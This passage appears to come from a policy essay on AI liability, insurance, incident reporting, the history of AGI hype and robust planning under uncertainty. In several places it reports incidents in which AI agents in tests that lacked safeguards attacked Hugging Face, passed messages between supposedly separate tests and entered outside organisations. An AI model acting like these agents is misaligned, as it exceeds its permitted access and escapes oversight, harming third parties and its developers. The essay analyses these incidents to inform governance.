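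Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida pleads both negligence and strict liability in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, which also names Sam Altman personally. A private claimant makes similar arguments in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026). Product liability law fits a chatbot on general sale better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, because the agents in that attack were part of an internal test and OpenAI had not sold them. The law on blasting is closer to the case of an experiment with hacking agents that lack the usual safeguards.

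The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model saves hospitals $100 million, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million of harm. Society is $80 million better off, but a strictly liable developer loses $10 million and withdraws the model. It could raise its price, but not if it has competitors that escape the rule. This objection is a good reason not to apply strict liability to everything AI does, but a much weaker reason not to apply it to a few dangerous activities, such as testing a model's ability to attack networks.

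### Losses too large to pay for

Both kinds of liability fail when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Suppose a company of that size is about to run a test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the expected damage prevented would be five times that amount.

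The real incentive would be even weaker, because much of a company's value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. In the example, the company is ignoring $950 million of expected loss. The extra damages that would make up for this depend on how likely the test is to end in such a near miss:

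| Chance of a near miss | Extra damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $95 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $950 billion |

The idea is attractive because it would make companies care about the risk before the catastrophe, without requiring a regulator to know which safeguards are best. It works only if smaller accidents of a similar kind tend to happen more often than the disasters themselves. In the last row, the company could not pay for the near miss either.

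A court would also have to estimate the probability and size of something that has never happened, and forecasters cannot agree on either. American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face had suffered $5 million of damage, nine times that would be $45 million, far below the figures in the table. Damages of $9.5 billion would also give a company a strong reason to hide a near miss.

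Liability therefore works best for harms that a company can pay for, though it can also encourage caution about larger harms with the same causes. For losses that no company could cover, governments need to require precautions in advance, such as isolating and monitoring dangerous tests. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to use its knowledge to prevent one, so these rules are needed even though they can be wrong and a regulator may know less than the company.

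### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or test certain models. Victims would then have someone to collect from, and an insurer might refuse to cover a laboratory that left its monitors off. Careful companies would pay lower premiums, which would reward safety without the government having to write detailed rules.

Insuring AI developers is difficult because insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any to go by. Insurers might charge every developer about the same, which would remove the reward for being careful, or exclude the worst outcomes from the policy. They also have limited money. Owners of American nuclear power stations have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but federal law caps what they owe after an accident because no private market would cover the worst case. An AI developer's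 policy that paid up to $10 billion would be very useful to a hospital network after a serious cyberattack, but would cover only a thousandth of a $10 trillion loss.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Reports of near misses can prevent harm without anyone having to win a lawsuit. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were sending messages between supposedly separate tests, other laboratories could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

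Reporting and liability conflict, however, because what a company reports can be used against it in court. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs, and a less thorough company might never have found it. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation that a pilot has promptly reported. A similar system for AI could punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself and keep the report out of court, while still letting victims sue over what happened. It would also need to require monitoring, since a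 laboratory could otherwise avoid the penalty for concealment by keeping no records.

Whistleblower protection helps when managers know about a problem and stay silent. After the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A protected channel to a regulator would have let such a person raise that concern earlier, and would cost the public very little. But this protection depends on employees recognising danger. The team that found the message board in May did not, so a whistleblower had nothing yet to reveal. Protection can also come too late, for example if a court reinstates an engineer two years after the company fired them.

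### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict what they will do, and their users can't fully control them, so it may be unfair to blame either. The Hugging Face attack looks like a clear example. No OpenAI employee chose the target or ordered the attack, and 700 agents carried it out together, following a plan no person wrote.

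Yet people at OpenAI made the decisions that allowed the attack on Hugging Face. They chose to test models without their usual safeguards, left the monitors off and restarted the evaluations after a server had crashed. They didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular to be responsible for it, just as a builder who leaves a crane unsecured in a storm is responsible for the damage without knowing which house it will hit.

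Matthias's argument also concerns blame more than payment, and the law often separates the two. An employer can owe compensation for an accident a driver caused on the job, even if the employer trained the driver well. Society can likewise make a company pay for what its agents do, whether or not anyone there deserves blame. Holding the agents responsible instead would be much worse, because an agent has no money and the company would have less reason to prevent the next attack.

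Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved or nobody can find the right one. Anthropic's models, for example, entered three outside organisations from another company's test environment, so Anthropic and that company could plausibly blame each other. One answer is to let a victim claim full damages from the company running the agent, which could then recover a share from the others.

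That answer fails if the agent runs on a stolen model, or on an open-weight model that an unknown person has downloaded. A developer that secured its weights badly might still owe the victim something for letting them be stolen. If a careful developer published the weights legally and the user cannot be found, the victim may have nobody to sue. Some countries compensate victims of hit-and-run accidents from a fund that all insured drivers pay into, and AI developers could pay into a similar one.

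## Can acting on the expectation of AGI do harm?

AI agents did the damage at Hugging Face, but people can also do harm by acting on a forecast of AGI, even if the forecast never comes true. In the 1980s, American and European governments and companies spent well over $1 billion responding to a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers, but those computers never appeared.

### How a forecast changes what it forecasts

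Reflexivity is the tendency of a forecast to change the thing it forecasts. As Sarma and colleagues explain, optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, while pessimistic ones may slow it down by discouraging investment. Suppose a breakthrough brings AGI two years closer, and each year cut from the expected wait attracts enough money to bring AGI another six months closer. The first two years bring one more, that year brings another six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Even a mistaken forecast can have this effect. If forecasters wrongly moved their date two years earlier, the extra money would bring AGI one year closer, so half of the predicted change would come true.

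The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The US Semiconductor Industry Association later used this trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could plan research for the same dates. A company that made chip-printing machines knew roughly what its customers would need in four years. Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep up with the trend, so they had to do the same. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

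Moore's law worked as a plan because anyone could count the components on a chip, and each step was small enough for engineers to prepare for. AGI has no agreed measure, so no company can tell its suppliers which part of it to deliver by 2029. Investors can still spend heavily on AGI, but the spending may not produce it.

Reflexivity also makes a good forecasting record harder to interpret. In Todd's scoring, the leaders of AI companies did fairly well, but they also control the budgets that determine how fast AI improves, so some of their accuracy came from carrying out their own plans.

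Fear of AGI can also lead people to build it. Two of the leading companies in the race exist partly because their founders feared what others would build. OpenAI warned in its 2015 founding announcement, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, of how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and its founders decided to build it themselves. Some of OpenAI's staff later left, partly because of concerns about safety, and founded Anthropic.

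### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The target was 100 million to a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as a typical workstation could make. Watkins writes in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the machine was meant to find out what its user wanted and then do it.

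This hope for a machine that could reason about many subjects was similar to the hope for AGI, a term that dates from 1997. Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so many people abroad took the plan seriously.

By June 1992, the project had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, according to a New York Times report that Watkins reproduces. Its researchers had built working parallel machines, but ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised ones. The government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project had also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

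### What the alarm set off

The largest response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) announced a programme to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history of it, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002). The programme's planners imagined computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. They also promised specific military uses, including a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles.

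DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe the Japanese project was a major threat. He thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate its language. But the project gave him what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting money out of Congress. The first proposal, in September 1982, was for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years, and the stated justification was competition with Japan. In the May 1983 version, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The programme's supporters needed a foreign threat, but which country posed it apparently mattered little to them.

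Japan had invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, but Britain chose to compete with its own programme, named after John Alvey, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1983), universities would do £50 million of research over five years, entirely at public expense, and companies would do another £300 million, with the government paying half. The public share was therefore about £200 million. The money was for software engineering, advanced chips, better ways for people to use computers, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", a form of AI.

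One member of the House of Lords asked how much Japan was spending. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial".

American companies also responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). MCC's main founder, William Norris, recruited reluctant competitors by reminding them of the Japanese plan, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* The Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort* reports that its first chief executive, the former intelligence official Bobby Inman, then drew attention to America's "supposed second-place status" in the race. Roland and Shiman put the consortium's spending at $300 million over eight years. Nearly all of its budget was private money, according to the National Academies' *The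 Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992).

Strategic Computing and MCC alone cost more than three times as much as the project that had caused the alarm.

### What the responses wasted and what they built

None of these programmes produced a thinking machine. The AI Now Institute says everyone acknowledges that Strategic Computing failed, but Roland and Shiman's verdict is mixed. DARPA cancelled both the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) disappointed most, although they had seemed the most promising at the start. But speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the navy got two planning systems that worked. By some accounts, a program for scheduling military transport was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

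The programme also paid for a service that made experimental chips for university researchers, who otherwise could rarely have tested their designs. The service was among the programme's clearest successes, and it would have been useful whether or not machine intelligence advanced. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme.

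A programme can spend its money effectively and still spend it on the wrong thing. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had funded networking instead of AI. Roland and Shiman also regard networking as the great gap in the programme's work on infrastructure. Nobody can know what the money would have achieved there, but an official trying to match a rival's project will find it harder to notice a better one.

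MCC's record is weaker. From 1985 to 1988, 70% of its programs for designing chips used LISP, then a popular language for AI research, but none of its member companies adopted the language. A vice president of Honeywell, a founding member, told Texas Monthly that the company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". MCC's work on packaging and connecting chips was much more productive.

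The consortium's indirect effects may have been larger. Congress had to relax antitrust law to let competitors do research together, and companies formed more than 200 other consortia in the following years, according to the IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*. MCC's choice of Austin also helped make the city a centre of the chip industry.

Alvey left a similar legacy. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who had directed the programme, credits it with better cooperation between universities and industry and a pool of skilled people, but admits that few commercially successful products had come out of it. He partly blames high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in what the researchers had invented.

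Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, is more enthusiastic about the effect on the rest of Europe. Before the alarm, companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact. Afterwards the European Commission set up a joint programme called ESPRIT, and Treleaven's university, University College London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. But Treleaven wrote this for an evaluation of the Japanese project, and gives that project much of the credit.

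Spending on people, shared tools and cooperation had more lasting benefits than spending on a particular kind of machine. But a country can train engineers without being alarmed about a rival, and the exaggeration also did harm. When the promised intelligence failed to appear, DARPA turned away from AI, and the field entered one of its "winters". The agency also redirected the programme towards high-speed scientific computing without declaring it a failure. Government auditors noticed in 1993, but Congress never asked for a proper accounting. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require one whenever it pays for a project on this scale.

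### AGI as a sales pitch

Critics of the AI industry see the same kind of salesmanship today. The best-known version of their case is *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies. *Artificial Power* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve any problem would seem to justify any sacrifice.

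One of the AI Now Institute's examples is Eric Schmidt, who has argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so it makes sense to build more data centres and let AI solve it. The institute replies that his argument ignores political will, international agreement and the practical work of rehousing people. It adds that the promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work.

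Schmidt's argument also has a problem with the arithmetic, because a data centre's expected climate benefit depends on how much it raises the chance of AGI, not on the overall chance. Suppose a data centre's emissions do $1 billion of damage, and AGI would bring climate benefits worth $20 billion. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, the expected benefit is $2 billion, and the data centre looks worthwhile. But if the data centre raises the chance of AGI by one percentage point, its own expected benefit is $200 million, a fifth of the damage.

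Brennan and colleagues also argue that the prospect of AGI strengthens a few firms. Companies have usually improved AI by using more data and computing power, which only the largest can afford. As long as investors expect AGI soon, they keep paying for more of both. Governments can treat the race to AGI as unstoppable and help their own companies win it instead of regulating them. A Noema magazine essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* adds that other approaches to AI "starve" as the money goes to AGI, which makes the prediction of AGI look more accurate than it was.

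People can defer to AI companies even on subjects the companies know little about. The AI Now Institute cites a paper in *Nature* whose authors claimed that an automated laboratory had found more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors in the work. Similarly, a hospital that expects AGI to transform medicine may listen to the company selling the software more than to the nurses who will have to use it.

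Some of this case has become less convincing. The AI Now Institute relies on scholars who say that language models can only rearrange what people have already created, which is hard to maintain after AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. It also cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may still be right, but recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

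The argument about power holds even if AI is highly capable. A company with a nearly general AI would have more influence over a government than a company with an overrated chatbot, and officials would be even more tempted to defer to that company. The AI Now Institute would have a stronger case against letting a few firms decide what to do about AGI if it dropped the claim that AGI is a myth.

### A poor goal for research

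In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to set good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. One trap is bad science. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, researchers can present almost any high test score as progress towards it, and no experiment can show that they have failed. They also ask who gets to choose the goals of AI research and what makes a goal worthwhile. They would replace AGI with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", although progress towards that is even harder to measure than progress towards AGI.

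Strategic Computing offers some support for their view. Its researchers succeeded at speech recognition, where anyone could check how many words the machine got right, and failed at machine intelligence in general. But Congress might never have paid for speech recognition alone. A grand goal can help fund useful smaller ones, but failing to reach it risks a backlash.

The recent success of language models is evidence on the other side. Developers built them for general use, and the same models have turned out to be good at mathematics, programming and translation. Researchers pursuing only specific goals might have built a separate system for each and never found that one model could do them all. Perhaps generality is a productive goal, but AGI is a poor test of whether anyone has achieved it. A laboratory could aim for a model that does well at many tasks and still state what result would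 count as failure on each one.

### Does AGI distract from present harm?

Critics also argue that worrying about AGI takes attention away from harm that AI does now, such as wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* calls claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract and says many people who focus on AGI want to give up all other socially useful work.

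Existential risk is the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The argument that talking about it leads people to do less about present harm has several steps, and each can fail, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows. Even if such talk increases hype and investment, that wouldn't prove that people do less about present harm. More investment puts AI into more workplaces, which gives more people a reason to complain about it.

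The first step may also reverse cause and effect. ChatGPT made AI popular with investors, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. This explains the boom after 2022 well, but not the origin of ChatGPT, since the company that built it was founded partly out of the same worry.

The analysis does accept one way that attention could be drawn away from present harm. Executives could well do this by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves. But the problem then is that legislators accept the offer, which executives can make whether or not they mention extinction.

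Researchers can test part of the distraction claim directly with survey experiments, which typically show different material to randomly chosen groups of people and then compare their answers to the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined the effect of narratives about existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who saw these narratives became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their concern about current harms should have fallen as their concern about catastrophe rose.

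This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But reading something in a survey may affect people differently from years of news coverage, and a participant gives up nothing by expressing concern, while a legislator has limited time. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harm. If it becomes worried about AGI and holds ten, split equally, present harm gets five hearings, one more than before. If it still holds four and gives two to AGI, present harm gets only two. The committee's members could give the same survey answers in both cases.

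The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. The two findings are compatible because one concerns individuals' worries and the other concerns institutions' agendas. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff and grants before and after AGI became a political subject, and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

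The laws passed so far are mixed evidence on whether preparing for AGI draws legislators away from present harms. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover copyright as well as systemic risk, so legislators can address both in one law. California's SB 53 is mostly about catastrophe, but nobody knows whether its sponsors would otherwise have spent the time on present harms or on something unrelated to AI.

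### Who gains from warnings, and who gains from dismissing them

As critics say, a company can profit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, but many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The officials who said in a survey that there was at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI don't gain if investors believe them.

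People can also benefit from dismissing the risk. A developer that wants to avoid outside testing benefits if legislators think loss of control is science fiction, and an academic who has spent twenty years calling AGI impossible has a reputation to protect. Such motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they cannot show whether it is true. Cooper's use of the Japanese threat was wrong because the threat was small, and would have been reasonable if Japan had been about to build a thinking machine.

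Present and future harms can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to deal with. For example, if AI-written falsehoods lead people to distrust health officials, a later pandemic could kill more of them. Even someone who worries only about extinction would then have a reason to work on misinformation now. Some conflict remains, because a specialist who spends a year studying how AI might resist being shut down cannot spend that year studying biased hiring software.

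### When preparation does harm

Preparing for AGI is most likely to encourage a race when a government measures its own effort against a rival's and can't check what the rival is doing. The British government was in roughly this position in 1983. The worst likely result of that race was wasted money, but a race to build AI that its makers may not be able to control is more dangerous. The kind of preparation also matters. A rival has little reason to fear a programme that repairs hospital software, but good reason to respond to a secret project to build AGI first, even if the officials behind it only wanted a larger budget.

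Power becomes more concentrated when governments rely on the leading companies to prepare for AGI. A government that depends on them for its forecasts, gives them long contracts and negotiates secret rules with them will find it difficult to oppose them later. Strategic Computing's chip service spread power more widely by giving university researchers something that only industry had. Governments could do the same now by funding computing power and access to the best models for outside researchers. But if a model could help someone attack a power grid, it may be sensible to restrict it to a few trusted organisations, even though this will give them an advantage over everyone else. A restriction with an end date and published criteria would at least make that advantage temporary.

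Work on AGI is most likely to lead to neglect of present harms when it takes money or staff from a fixed budget and would be useless without AGI. Neglect is also likely when officials use a possible future benefit to excuse a definite present harm, as in Schmidt's argument about the climate. A regulator who moves ten inspectors from faulty medical software to hypothetical superintelligence makes current patients less safe, whatever the inspectors find. If the regulator instead hires ten new people who can test both kinds of system, current patients lose nothing and may benefit.

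## Which preparations are worth making whether or not AGI arrives?

Hiring people who can test both today's medical software and future AI benefits a regulator even if AGI never arrives. Most measures are harder to judge. A licensing system for AI models might prevent a disaster if AGI arrives in 2029, but might only delay useful products if it never does. The model that weighs preparing against waiting can compare such measures, but it requires a numerical probability of AGI, and officials may never agree on one.

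### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Analysts call this situation deep uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, uses the term for cases in which nobody can assign particular probabilities to the possible futures. Under such uncertainty, plans that rely on a single forecast tend to go wrong in one of two ways, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). Either people cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they agree and the plan fails when something else happens.

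Robust decision-making, a method RAND analysts set out in 2003, starts with policies instead of a forecast. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in all of them, even if it is not the best in any. Dutch flood planners work in a similar way.

One way to compare the results is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests climate policies against 100 models and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a rule known as minimax regret.

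The table applies the same rule to AGI, using illustrative numbers. Each number is the total cost of a policy, including the harm it fails to prevent, followed by the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AGI soon | AGI late | AGI never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 (75) | 30 (18) | 0 (0) | 75 |
| Build public expertise and testing capacity | 40 (15) | 12 (0) | 2 (2) | 15 |
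| License AI models strictly | 25 (0) | 25 (13) | 25 (25) | 25 |

A policy's regret is how much greater its loss is than the best policy's. If AGI comes soon, licensing has the smallest loss, 25, and doing nothing has a regret of 75. If AGI never comes, doing nothing has the smallest loss, and licensing has a regret of 25. Building capacity never has a regret of more than 15, so it has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies.

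A more cautious government might compare only the worst-case cost of each policy and choose licensing, because 25 is less than 40. The review of climate economics describes this kind of rule as often too conservative. In this example, the rule means paying 25 even if there turns out to be nothing to prevent.

### What "no regret" leaves out

Now suppose that public experts are less useful in an emergency than their supporters hope, so that building capacity costs 60 instead of 40 if AGI comes soon. The largest regret from building capacity rises to 35, and licensing becomes the better choice. The two policies would tie if that cost were 50. The method doesn't require agreement on when AGI will come, but it still needs an estimate of how well each policy would work, and people may disagree about that just as much.

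Even rough probabilities can help. If we rule out late arrival, building capacity at the original cost of 40 is the cheapest policy on average for any probability of early AGI between about 3% and 61%. At a cost of 60, the range shrinks to between about 5% and 40%. An official who thinks early AGI is 20% likely should therefore build capacity at either cost, even though it is not the minimax regret choice at 60.

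Oddly, adding a bad option can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose the original table also included an emergency halt to AI development that would cost 10 if AGI came soon and 60 otherwise. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost of early AGI from 25 to 10, which raises the largest regret for capacity to 30 and leaves that for licensing at 25. The rule therefore switches from capacity to licensing.

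Even in the original table, building capacity is also better described as "low-regret" than "no-regret", because it costs 2 if AGI never comes, while doing nothing costs 0. A measure beats doing nothing in every future only if it is worth its cost without AGI, as repairing insecure hospital software probably is.

### Sorting policies by timeline

In their review of forecasting, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Those that are useful on any timeline include giving governments technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular kind of AI, so they should remain useful even if something else replaces today's language models.

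Whether other policies make sense depends on when AGI arrives. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming that AGI is close, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it is not. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state such assumptions openly and to say when they will reconsider them.

They also recommend a different trigger for each area of policy:

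| Area | What should prompt action | What has to happen beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A model shows a dangerous ability, and real-world obstacles would not stop people from using it | Government testers get access to models before release |
| Innovation | Nothing in particular, since support should be continuous | Steady funding for research, training and computing |
| Economic adjustment | Jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Legislators create benefit and retraining systems that can expand |

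They advise basing security plans on the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also argue that stopping and restarting innovation programmes whenever forecasts change is expensive. For example, a doctoral student who loses a grant for two years is unlikely to come back.

The advice on innovation, to support all AI research steadily, is robust only if we assume that more capable AI is good whenever AGI arrives, and even if it never does. Someone who thinks AGI could arrive by 2029 and escape human control has good reason to oppose public funding for faster AI research, though not for safety research.

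### Should a tripwire act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose observable signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. The British government cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, showing that leading models succeeded about half the time on four-minute software tasks in March 2024 and on 12-hour tasks in February 2026. The task length doubled roughly every three months. If the trend continued, models would have reached 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about the end of October 2026.

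But they warn against treating such signs as tripwires that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what it means when a model crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, takes the opposite view. Xavier wants stricter limits on access, independent review or even suspension to "activate automatically" when a public body sees certain capabilities or patterns of incidents.

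Earlier milestones did not change policy, but this supports Xavier at least as much as it supports Sarma and colleagues. No government had committed beforehand to act when a model passed a bar exam, so it is unsurprising that none did. Automatic responses seem sensible when they are easy to reverse. A tax office could suspend an AI agent as soon as its error rate passed 2%, and restore it the next week if the errors were harmless. An automatic shutdown of a country's data centres would be reckless, because one faulty test could cut off hospitals. For large decisions, a law could make the review automatic but leave the response open, for example by giving a minister 30 days to decide what to do and publish the reasons.

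### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take the case for public capacity much further. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with both leaving AI to the market and restricting frontier models until developers can prove they are safe. The argument has four assumptions:

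1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

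The third assumption is aimed at people who distrust regulation. If oversight is coming anyway, they can only choose between a government that understands AI and one that panics. Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear technology. Many people think governments have regulated nuclear power too heavily, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give governments better information. Leading developers would report regularly and confidentially to a federal agency, and publish whatever was not sensitive. Winter and Bullock suggest the burden could be small, because a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would essentially have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies' safety plans were adequate and whether the companies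 followed them. Whistleblowers would get wider protection than under California's SB 53, which protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to deal with such risks. A bill in Congress would protect anyone who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one had broken a law.

One possible preparation is a law that lets an agency define "frontier model", so that the definition can change quickly. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to correct the $100 million threshold.

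Winter and Bullock also want Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing office, a legal mandate and more money. Under their plan, the government would write security standards for AI companies, which it could make a condition of federal contracts, and create a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in an emergency. Congress would not block states' AI laws before deciding on a federal approach.

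Their proposals are low-regret by design, but Winter and Bullock admit that most of them would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

### Is almost any spending on capacity justified?

Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" to describe the budget. They argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. Even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, they write, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

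This does not follow, because the argument leaves out how much a successful programme would reduce the risk. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of lowering the probability of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point has an expected benefit of $500 million, a twentieth of its cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the possible loss would have to be $20,000 trillion, well over a century of world output. Someone who counts all future generations might accept that figure, but would then face the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

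Governments also have limited budgets, so they must choose between worthwhile programmes. If one programme prevents $5 of expected loss for each dollar spent and another prevents $2, a government with money for only one should fund the first, even though both prevent more loss than they cost. Skilled people may be even scarcer than money. If only 1,000 people in a country can test frontier models well, doubling the budget will mostly raise their pay until more finish training. Political capital is the scarcest of the three. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill on AI testing may displace another bill.

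Winter and Bullock's practical advice is still sound. They think even Britain spends far too little, though its government gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what the American counterpart receives. A government with a handful of experts can probably multiply its spending several times before more money stops helping.

Winter and Bullock also say that the only drawbacks that matter are expense and harm to innovation. The announcement of their essay, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), accepts that some safety measures do harm innovation. But new powers can also be misused, and the essay takes this risk seriously. It deliberately leaves wider emergency powers out of its proposals, citing the US government's apparent use of powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. It also suggests that officials should use only AI systems that refuse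 illegal orders. Winter and Bullock think good testing, by contrast, would seldom help a government do harm.

Events since April give some reason to doubt this. Critics say the system built around the June order's classified test amounts to licensing, and a government that can test models well can also decide more precisely which company to hold back. But officials had no formal test when they forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, so a government that lacks expertise can still do harm. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the danger better than having fewer experts.

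If misuse did an expected harm of 4 in every future, the largest regret for capacity in the regret table would rise from 15 to 19, still below the 25 for licensing. The harm would have to exceed 10 to change the result, and officials could misuse licensing powers too.

### Planning for abilities instead of threats

A government that accepts that capacity is worthwhile must still decide which capacity to build. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that armed forces and disaster agencies already use. Planners ask what the government would need to be able to do in each of many crises, instead of ranking threats by likelihood.

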